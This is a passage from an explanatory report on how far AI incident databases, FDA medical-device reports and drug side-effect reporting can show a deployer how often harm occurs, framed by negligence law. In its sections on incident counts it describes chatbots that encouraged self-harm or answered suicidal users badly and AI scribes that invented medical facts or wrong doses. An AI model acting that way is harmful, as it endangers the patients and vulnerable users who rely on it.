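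Filing similar injuries under the first incident is sensible cataloguing, but it makes them harder to count. If the editors filed 20 injuries from the same AI scribe under the first one, a manager who counted incident numbers would find one. The manager would have to count the variants too, and would still miss any that nobody submitted after the first story appeared.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, tends to overcount incidents. Its software groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit six months after an injury can become a second incident. Two of its entries for 12 November 2026 concern suspected cheating with AI glasses in the same South Korean exam for tax accountants. The monitor also includes general articles about a type of harm.

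Mengesha and colleagues show how much this can inflate a count. They searched for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that these entries represented two conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one about a statement from OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other about a collection of harmful chatbot characters.

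Even a single, separate injury may have had another cause. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who drew on their work with more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, think it is sometimes impossible to establish that an injury would not have happened without the AI system. Reports of Tesla crashes, for example, often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from the next. Compulsory reporting would only partly help, because the deployer may not have kept the logs or may never have recorded what the user typed.

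Suppose the database receives an average of 0.5 reports per million appointments that wrongly blame the scribe for someone else's mistake. Two reports would then raise the chance of the higher rate to 22%, instead of 87%, and the expected loss would be about $263,000. Due care would no longer require the nurses' check. So few mistaken reports can have this effect because genuine reports are even rarer at the lower rate.

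Editors have classified 188 incidents in the AI Incident Database under a scheme that labels each suspected technical cause as "known" or "potential". A deployer could give less weight to the potential causes. But nobody has applied the scheme to the whole database, and the labels don't include probabilities.

### When somebody knows the exposure

Self-driving cars are the exception among AI systems in that their incident rate can be estimated, because American regulators require companies to report crashes and there are reasonable estimates of the miles driven. Using the federal reports, Mengesha and colleagues found 537 incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Although the count almost doubled, the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so the rate fell from around 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4.

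Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage from an industry association's annual totals and from the dates on which Waymo, the largest operator, announced that it had passed 100 million and 200 million miles. Allowing for the uncertainty in these figures, they estimated a 91% probability that the cars were driving more while causing less harm per mile.

They tried the same approach for chatbots and self-harm, where no regulator collects data. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations contain signs of suicidal planning, about 0.15%, and how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Assuming that other companies' chatbots were similar, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million such conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from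 60% of the conversations to about a third. They put the probability of an improvement at only 59%. The assumption about other companies is weak because many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are keen users of chatbots that play a character, and those chatbots may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

The numbers of conversations and bad responses came from outside the incident databases, which provided only a minimum that was far too low. The clinics could not repeat the exercise for their scribe unless its supplier published similar figures, which a supplier has good reason to do if its product is getting safer.

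California allows a more direct test of an incident database, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Allowing for slow reporting raised it to 0.199 at best, which could still easily be due to chance.

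Abraham and colleagues also used each set of data to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as rapid growth or a stable high level. The two classifications matched for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the database cannot measure risk by itself. Their conclusion is more convincing because McGregor, who created the database, co-wrote the paper.

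The test probably makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database's self-driving incidents include Teslas with a driver in charge and a few crashes outside California, which don't belong in the state's figures. With so few incidents a month, even a fair sample would match the full record only loosely. Still, self-driving car crashes are dramatic and easy to attribute, and reporters follow them closely. If the database cannot track changes in risk there, it is unlikely to do better with errors in medical notes.

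### What a deployer can still learn

A report can show that a failure is possible. A clinic that has read about the Australian case can hardly call it unforeseeable that an AI scribe would invent a medical fact, even though nobody can tell from that case how often this happens. As with the warning above the pharmacy's chat window, a clinic can then owe its patients an inexpensive precaution even when the rate is unknown. Suppose the clinics could make doctors confirm every dose on screen for $20,000 a year, and that this would prevent half of the injuries. Even at the lower of the two rates, it would save $25,000 a year. The clinics owe their patients that precaution however many reports there are, as long as they have reason to think that the scribe can get a dose wrong. One good report could be enough to alert a manager who had never considered that possibility.

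The $300,000 check, by contrast, is worth paying for only if injuries are fairly common. Reports in a public database will rarely prove that. An injured patient who argues that two or three reports obliged the clinics to hire the nurses should have to show roughly how many appointments those reports were drawn from, and that each describes a different patient. In the Quarry Market case, the mall's expert at least had crime figures and a population to divide them by.

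The details of a report are often more useful than the number of reports. Abraham and colleagues found that someone who knew the industry could tell from the database's entries on self-driving cars when Waymo started testing in California, when Cruise expanded there and when it withdrew. Those dates explained much of the change in risk that did not show up in the monthly counts. Similarly, a pharmacist who reads that a scribe confused two drugs with similar names learns which other pairs of names to test.

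The clinics can then measure the problem in their own records, where they know the exposure exactly and don't have to guess how many injuries the newspapers missed. Wrong doses are much more common than serious injuries, so a modest sample is enough. If staff compared 3,000 of the scribe's notes with the recordings and found no wrong doses, they could be about 95% confident that the scribe makes fewer than one such error in 1,000 appointments. If they found three, the clinics should expect about 100 wrong doses a year.

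## What studies show about the FDA's medical device reports

AI incident databases depend on what journalists notice and volunteers send in. American law, by contrast, requires manufacturers and hospitals to report when a medical device may have killed or seriously injured someone. Hospitals that use these devices are much like AI deployers, and the manufacturers are much like AI developers. Researchers have studied the device reports for forty years, and their findings are a fair guide to how much a careful deployer could learn from compulsory AI incident reports.

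### Who has to report, and how fast

Before 1984 reporting was voluntary, and the FDA received about 2,500 reports a year. A rule that took effect in December 1984 required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. *Medical Devices* (1989), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA received about 18,000 reports a year over the next three years. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the duty to hospitals, nursing homes and distributors, and the FDA set up its MAUDE database in 1992 to handle the extra reports.

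| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need a fix to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

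Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so reporting most near misses is voluntary for them. Doctors and patients can report problems but are not required to. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, noted in 2025 that manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports.

In 2026 the FDA began merging its databases. On 11 March it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), starting with reports about drugs, vaccines and animal products. The FDA's announcement scheduled MAUDE's replacement for May. By June, Chen's guide for device makers, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), described AEMS as MAUDE's successor. The launch did not change what companies have to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). MAUDE's public search went back only ten years and showed at most 500 records at a time, according to the consultancy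 Emergo by UL. If AEMS is easier to search, hospitals will have less excuse for not searching it. The studies of data quality and recalls all used reports collected under the name MAUDE.

### What hospitals left out

The earliest good measurement of how many device problems reach the FDA comes from GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986). GAO asked a nationally representative sample of hospitals about the most significant problems they had with ten kinds of device in 1984. Staff described 1,176 problems, and the FDA had not heard about 99% of them. About 9% of the problems had injured someone, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death.

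Hospitals had reported 51% of the problems to someone outside the hospital, usually the manufacturer or distributor, a figure that GAO repeated to Congress in *Medical Devices* (1987). Most of these reports were oral. When a problem had injured a patient, hospitals reported it to an outsider less than half the time. Slightly more than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting programme.

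Manufacturers were slow to comply with the 1984 rule too. GAO (1989) found that in any given year, only about a quarter of the companies the FDA expected to report did so.

Requiring hospitals to report device problems helped less than Congress had hoped. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 extra reports a year, but the FDA received about 3,200 a year from hospitals and similar facilities between 1992 and 1995, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997). Over those four years, hospitals reported 978 deaths, while manufacturers reported 5,976. GAO concluded that hospitals might have failed to report about 5,000 deaths.

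That estimate is probably too high, because manufacturers then had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they were sure their device had not caused the problem, whereas hospitals only had to report deaths that a device might have caused. But the FDA had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 after comparing the number of reports from hospitals and manufacturers. The conclusion is believable because only 46% of 468 facilities surveyed in three states knew that they had to report, and hospital staff also feared being sued.

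Newer evidence suggests the problem persists internationally. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45% said they had come across an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. Results varied so much between surveys that these averages are rough.

Finding few reports about a device therefore gives a hospital little assurance that it is safe. As in the AI scribe example, a low reporting rate also makes each report more significant.

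### Deaths in the wrong category and late reports

Each MAUDE report has a category: death, injury, malfunction or other. Lalani and colleagues (2021) used software to search the written descriptions for signs that a patient had died. Nearly a quarter of the deaths were in a category other than death, so a hospital that searched only the death category would have missed them. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (2026) uses this finding to argue that official figures understate deaths from devices.

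Misfiling can also delay the FDA's response. In the mid-1990s the agency could not keep up with its reports, partly because it received so many complaints about silicone breast implants. GAO found in 1997 that the agency had dealt with deaths and serious injuries first and let about 48,900 malfunction reports pile up. Staff did not enter many of them into the system until 1996. A death that a manufacturer had reported as a malfunction could have been in that backlog.

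Everhart and colleagues checked how often manufacturers meet the 30-day deadline. For 4.43 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date its report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) gives the results. Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and 13.6% late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The headline figure of 1.2 million missed deadlines also includes the remaining 15.5%, which had missing or invalid dates.

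Reports about high-risk devices were late most often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. But three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so most companies reported on time much more often than the average suggests.

One of the companies, Becton Dickinson, said its reports were not delayed customer complaints. After an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records and found events it should have reported, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies were late or whether the delays had hurt anyone.

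### Reports the public could not see

For about two decades the FDA also let some manufacturers send in quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. It called this alternative summary reporting and kept the spreadsheets out of the public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had used the programme to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017. In 2016 the public database had 84 reports about surgical staplers, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000.

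A surgeon who carefully checked MAUDE that year would have badly misjudged how often staplers fail. The publicity factor in *Timberwalk* sensibly accounts for this. Hidden reports cannot give a hospital constructive notice, although the manufacturers that wrote them had actual notice.

The FDA defended the exemptions as a more efficient way to review familiar problems, then ended the programme in 2019. By then it had started a public version for malfunctions only, which lets makers of many kinds of device combine similar malfunctions into one quarterly report. Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries* described this version at its launch in August 2018.

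The FDA also kept granting unpublished exemptions, according to a BMJ study that Kenner (2026) covered in November for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. In 38% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described the device problem as "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly listed a single event, so anyone counting would have missed nearly 12,000 events. A deployer relying on such a database would have to check how many events each report covers, and that number might be wrong.

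### Morcellators and duodenoscopes

Two devices show how a hazard can get past this system at different points. A power morcellator is a surgical tool with a spinning blade that cuts tissue into strips small enough to pull out through a keyhole incision. Gynaecologists had used it since the 1990s to remove benign growths called fibroids, or the whole uterus. If the tissue contains an undetected cancer, the blade can scatter it around the abdomen.

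In 2006 a pathologist in Pennsylvania, Robert Lamparter, warned Johnson & Johnson, a leading manufacturer, about this danger. The FDA received no report of it until December 2013. That October, a surgeon in Boston had used a morcellator on Amy Reed, an anaesthetist who turned out to have a hidden cancer. She and her husband, a heart surgeon, campaigned for a ban. On 17 April 2014 the FDA advised surgeons not to use morcellators for fibroids, and that November it called for a boxed warning, its strongest kind.

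Using published medical studies, the FDA estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma, a type of cancer. MAUDE could not have supplied that figure. A hospital that searched MAUDE in 2012 would have found nothing about the danger, although a search of the medical literature might have revealed it.

The reports about duodenoscopes came earlier. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass down the throat to treat blocked bile ducts. The tip has a small moving part that is hard to clean, so bacteria can travel from one patient to the next. In 2012 a hospital in Rotterdam traced an outbreak to a new Olympus model. In autumn 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the FDA that duodenoscopes might be spreading drug-resistant bacteria.

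In 2013 and 2014, the FDA received 75 reports of possible infections in about 135 patients. It did not warn the public until 19 February 2015, just after news broke of two deaths at a Los Angeles hospital. In 2018 Olympus pleaded guilty to failing to send required information to the FDA about infections in 2012 and 2013, and agreed to pay $85 million.

Hospital staff and public health investigators noticed this hazard first, but by late 2014 other hospitals could probably have learned of it from MAUDE. A patient infected that winter could have argued that her hospital should have checked it. Her hospital could also have followed the example of a Seattle hospital that had begun testing its scopes for bacteria and holding them back until they tested clean.

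After the publicity about both devices, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals where such incidents had occurred without a matching report in its database. Staff there had too little training in the reporting rules, according to *FDA investigation finds underreporting of medical device problems*, a law firm's account.

Publicity can also produce a surge in reports after regulators have acted. Essure, a contraceptive coil that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes, went on sale in 2002 and received a boxed warning in 2016. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, found 4,994 eligible MAUDE reports from the first ten months of 2018, when thousands of women were suing its maker, Bayer. Many of those women may have had the coil for years, so the count is a poor measure of new injuries in 2018.

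### What MAUDE records about AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, most of them for reading medical scans. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 of them to MAUDE and found only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most reports concerned a machine that identifies microbes or a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because nobody knows how often people used each device and the makers of these products may be more diligent about reporting.

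Reports about software-only products are also rare in the wider database. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million reports about all devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes having to screen records by hand to find AI devices, because the standard device names have no codes for AI.

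The reports that do exist leave out much of what another hospital would need. None of the 943 reports includes the event's location. About 32% lack a date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Location is especially important for AI, because a tool that works well in one hospital may work badly on another's patients.

The categories can also mislead. Both reports labelled as deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and neither death appeared to be related to the meter. One report labelled as an injury described a heart test that wrongly cleared a patient, who then had serious chest pain. The manufacturer found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. The only two reports about a system for monitoring patients' heart rates were labelled as malfunctions, but in each case the system had failed to send an emergency alert.

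The main gap in MAUDE, which better form-filling would not fix, is that it collects reports of individual events, while many AI failures are visible only across a large group of patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the device, and no report about a single patient would reveal it.

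A gradual loss of accuracy goes unreported for the same reason. Suppose a hospital's software misses 5% of the tumours on its chest scans, as its supplier said it would. The hospital then buys new scanners whose images look slightly different, and the software starts to miss 9%. With 1,000 tumours a year, that is 40 more missed tumours, but each looks like the expected misses, so doctors have no malfunction to report. The hospital could find the change only by regularly comparing the software's results with patients' later diagnoses.

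Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about any significant change to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device, and that they check whether it treats similar patients alike. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but the supplier of the chest software might never hear about the new scanners, so the hospital would still have to do its own checking. MAUDE has no category for declining accuracy, so a hospital could hardly cite the lack of such reports in its defense.

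The FDA's categories also miss some problems with other devices. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, 14,605 device reports received between May and September 2026 carried a code meaning that no suitable term for the problem was available.

### Do the reports make patients safer?

A recall, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, is one sign that someone has acted on a hazard. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared recalls with safety reports for 903 AI-enabled devices. They used MAUDE and the notices that manufacturers send to users in 18 European countries when correcting a problem.

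| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |

Devices with MAUDE reports were much more likely to be recalled, which suggests that the reports track real problems. But they are not a reliable early warning, because 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no MAUDE report. The study did not require a report to come before the recall, so some reports may have followed it. Widely used devices may also have more reports and more recalls.

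The evidence that reports help the FDA detect hazards is stronger. The agency usually bases its public warnings about devices on direct reports or on surveillance that regulators started themselves, according to *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020). Everhart and colleagues, who documented the late reports, accept that MAUDE often informs the FDA's safety actions.

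Testing before approval cannot replace these reports. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that more than a third of the high-risk treatment devices the FDA approved in a ten-year period later had serious recalls, and that researchers found no consistent features that would have identified them in advance. MAUDE is also cheap for a system that covers every device on the American market. According to GAO, the FDA spent about $8 million on device reporting in 1996.

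Detecting a hazard protects patients only if doctors then do something safer. Surgeons largely stopped using morcellators after the 2014 warning, which must have spared some women the spread of a hidden cancer, but many patients had a larger incision instead. Harris and colleagues (2016) compared hysterectomies in Michigan before and after the warning and found that major complications other than blood transfusions rose from 2.2% to 2.8%. Other changes at the time may have contributed to the rise, and the study did not count the cancers that the warning kept from spreading, so it cannot show whether women were better off overall.

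Nobody has measured MAUDE's overall effect on injuries, and it would be hard to do now. The 1984 rule applied to all manufacturers at once, so there is no comparison group of similar devices without reporting. Comparing the years before and after the rule does not help much either, because the main record of injuries is the reports themselves, which rose when reporting became compulsory. As GAO complained in 1997, the FDA did not routinely record what it or the manufacturers had done about a reported problem. It also did not routinely send the results of its analyses to hospitals, which chose and used the devices.

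In 1986 GAO suggested a different design, in which a representative sample of hospitals would volunteer to report device problems directly to manufacturers. With a known group of hospitals, the FDA could have estimated how often devices failed, and perhaps compared those hospitals with others. The health department objected that hospitals had been reluctant to join a similar scheme in 1980. The BMJ editorial published with the study of late reports makes a related case for active surveillance, in which researchers look for injuries without waiting for reports, using routine health records that also include patients the device did not hurt.

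## What studies show about drug side-effect reporting

Drug reports are easier to trace than device reports. Regulators have collected them since the 1960s, and researchers have followed many of them from a doctor's first suspicion to the regulator's decision, and sometimes to the effect on patients.

The system for reporting drug side effects grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In 1961 an Australian doctor named McBride wrote to the Lancet, a medical journal, to suggest that thalidomide, a sedative, was deforming babies. About 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had malformations, compared with about 1.5% normally, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. A German doctor, Lenz, raised the same suspicion at about the same time. Until then, such warnings had depended on a doctor deciding to write to a journal. After the disaster, governments organised systems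 to collect spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports of suspected harm from doctors, companies and patients.

A spontaneous report of a side effect protects patients only if several other things happen. Similar reports have to form a signal, a pattern that suggests a new hazard and justifies investigation. The regulator has to investigate and, if the hazard looks real, strengthen the warning or take the drug off the market. Doctors then have to prescribe something else, and the alternative has to be safer. A report about a chatbot would have to lead to similar steps before it protected a customer.

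### How many side effects get reported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not reached one. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report represents between five and six reactions at an under-reporting rate of 82%, and 50 at 98%.

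Evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than other reactions. Across five studies in general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, while the median across five hospital studies was 95%. Twenty years later, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) still cited an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

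The reporting rate also varies greatly from one reaction to another. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national reporting programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, however, staff had reported about 72% of patients with severe skin reactions. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared British reports with hospital admissions for twenty kinds of reaction. The number of reports ranged from none to 130% of the number of admissions. Because reporting varies this much, a drug with 40 reports may be safer than one with ten.

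Much of the under-reporting of drug side effects comes from the health professionals who are supposed to report them. A 2009 review, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, strongly linked under-reporting to what these professionals knew and thought about reporting. The European Union tried to get more reports through drug-safety reforms that it adopted in 2010 and put into effect in July 2012. Valinciute-Jankauskiene and Kubiliene (2021), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting by Patients in 12 European Countries*, surveyed regulators in countries that began taking reports directly from patients in 2012 or 2013. The number of reports rose significantly in every country. This shows that patients will report side effects when allowed to, but not whether their reports revealed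 hazards that doctors had missed.

### How reports become a signal

Reports don't show how many people took a drug, so analysts often compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them concern a new drug.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other side effects |
|---|---|---|
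| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 98,900 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) / (100 / 99,000) = 19.8

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug and about 0.1% of the reports about all the others, so the ratio is about 20. That certainly warrants investigation, but it does not mean that the drug makes liver failure 20 times as likely. If the drug had caused fewer rashes and headaches, so that there were 180 reports of other side effects instead of 980, the same 20 reports of liver failure would give a ratio of 99, about five times as high, even though the drug would be safer overall.

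Publicity distorts the ratio too. Suppose a newspaper reports that the drug may damage the liver, and doctors who read the story send in 40 old cases they had never reported. The ratio jumps from 20 to 57, although nobody else has been hurt. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to such methods, calls this notoriety bias. A scandal about another drug can also hide a signal. If lawyers filed 900 reports of liver failure about that drug, c would rise to 1,000 and the new drug's ratio would fall to 2.

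The guide warns that these ratios cannot prove cause, measure how common a side effect is or rank drugs by danger. It cites a study of 100 published analyses, which found that many overstated the causal link. Some evidence suggests that the ratios track real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* reports that, across 15 pairs of drug and side effect, higher ratios went with higher risks in separate studies of patients. But the researchers had picked pairs for which European regulators had already found enough evidence to act, so the comparison could not show how often a high ratio is a false alarm.

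A PRR is attractive for AI because it doesn't require exposure figures, which AI incident databases seldom have. But it needs many consistently labeled reports. With fewer than 1,500 incidents in the AI Incident Database, the top left cell of the table would often hold two or three reports, and a single news story could double that number.

FDA staff regularly screen the drug reports, and a 2007 law requires the agency to publish a list of new potential signals every quarter. The agency received about 6 million reports a year about all the products it regulates, according to the announcement of its new database. In a typical year it listed 48 potential drug signals (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022, *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*), few enough for a hospital pharmacist to read in an afternoon.

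The list is therefore a much better basis for constructive notice than the database behind it. A hospital that ignored an entry would still have a reasonable defence. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the page that carries the list, states that an entry means only that the agency is evaluating a signal. The agency does not advise doctors to stop prescribing the drug in the meantime. But paying closer attention to patients who take it would require little effort, so a court could expect it.

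### From signal to warning or withdrawal

Dhodapkar and colleagues traced all 603 potential signals that the FDA listed between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, taking action in 322 cases (78%). All but three of those 322 involved a change to the drug's label, and 59 involved a public communication such as a safety alert.

The 78% success rate is less remarkable than it would be for unscreened reports, because FDA staff had already judged these signals worth pursuing. Adding a sentence to a label also takes little effort, so the agency may do it on fairly weak evidence. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for published research on the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant publications for 57 of the resolved signals, but at least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of them. The agency either had unpublished evidence or acted on little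 evidence. Most of the publications were case reports, which add anecdotes but don't show how often the harm occurs.

The lack of a published study matters less for notice than for proof of cause, because a label change puts a doctor on notice with or without one. The Supreme Court took a similar view of early evidence in *Matrixx*, though that case was about investors.

Drug withdrawals, where the stakes are higher, follow the same pattern. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew somewhere in the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For 71% of the drugs, case reports were the best evidence available before withdrawal. Randomised trials or reviews of such trials were the best evidence for only about 7%. Reliance on case reports fell from 85% for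 drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last figure covers only 26 drugs.

The median gap between the first report of the side effect and the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was three years, but a quarter of those took eight or more. Side effects were reported sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to faster decisions afterwards. Regulators in different countries also often disagreed. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

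The study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it doesn't show that doctors should act on the first report. It leaves out every alarming report that proved unfounded. A hospital that dropped each drug at the first report would have given up many good ones, while one that waited for the withdrawal would have exposed its patients to harmful drugs for years. As in the AI scribe example, the sensible course is to take easy precautions early and more burdensome ones when the evidence improves.

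### Whether doctors prescribe differently

The broadest evidence on warnings is a review of 49 studies published between 1990 and 2010, summarised in UChicago Medicine's *Study: Communicating health risk is a risky task for FDA* (2012). The effect depended largely on what the FDA asked for. After it warned that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone might harm the heart, many patients moved to other drugs. Requests for extra monitoring had much less effect. For example, blood sugar testing rates did not change after the FDA recommended checking patients on antipsychotics for diabetes.

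Warnings about cisapride, a heartburn drug, concerned a mistake similar to the pharmacy chatbot's. Doctors received the first warning not to combine it with certain other medicines in February 1995, but prescribing changed little until after the third warning, in June 1998. A doctor who prescribed a dangerous combination in 1996 had clear notice, but so did many colleagues who did the same. Their slowness to change might have helped the doctor's defense under *Roe*, but it should not have under *The T.J. Hooper*, because leaving out one of the two drugs was easy.

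According to the review, warnings worked best when they were simple and specific, when patients had an alternative, and when the FDA repeated them. Scottish evidence is consistent with this. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compared warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. There was much stronger evidence that prescribing fell in response to the 2004 warning, which differed markedly from the later one in its design and in how the regulator distributed it.

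Some of the reported effects of warnings are probably too large. Many studies only compare prescribing before and after a warning, and *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that studies which allow for existing trends tend to find smaller or mixed effects. In Canada, for instance, rosiglitazone prescriptions peaked in May 2007 and had already fallen substantially by October, a month before the official warning. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not determine whether the warning had reduced prescribing further.

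*A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* explains that the European reforms made manufacturers responsible for monitoring whether measures to reduce a drug's risks have worked. That is a good rule, but there is little evidence about the reforms themselves. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that the new European safety committee evaluated between 2012 and 2016, to find which features predicted a change to the product information. Like the count of patients' reports, this measures what regulators did and doesn't show whether fewer people were hurt.

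### The dispute over antidepressants

Changing what doctors prescribe helps only if patients end up better off. After FDA communications about the risks of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, prescriptions fell by 38% in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* suggests that this may have harmed public health, presumably because some patients who would have taken the drug went on smoking.

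The fiercest argument is about antidepressants. The FDA combined the results of short trials in children and adolescents and found that those taking the drugs were 1.95 times as likely to show suicidal thoughts or behaviour as those taking a placebo. It required a boxed warning in October 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007, because it wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely.

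*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai et al., 2024) reviewed 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. The only one that measured how closely doctors monitored patients found no increase in monitoring. Several found that young people saw doctors less often for depression and received less treatment. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose markedly after the warnings, and so did suicides.

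In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argued that the trials justified the warning and that the studies blaming it for suicides were weak. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* also rejects the claim that falling prescriptions caused more suicides. Much of this research compares national trends. Even if prescriptions fall and suicides rise in the same years, the young people who died may not be the ones who went without treatment. Wayne Goodman chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning. In a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praised the paper but pointed out that its evidence was also mostly correlational.

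The 2024 review is the best evidence on the warning's effects because it excluded studies with the weakest designs. Its evidence that care declined is stronger than its evidence about deaths. Neither finding contradicts the trials, because a drug can increase suicidal thoughts in some patients while a warning about it leaves others without treatment they need. Regulators still use warnings. In October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new and updated safety information for patients taking antidepressants.

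In the Hand formula, the benefits that patients lose because of a precaution are part of B, the burden of taking it. If the pharmacy chain stopped its chatbot from answering questions about drug combinations, some customers would ask a pharmacist and others would take both pills without asking. The chain should compare the chatbot's mistakes with what its customers would do without it. A plaintiff's lawyer will seldom mention the customers who would take both pills without asking.

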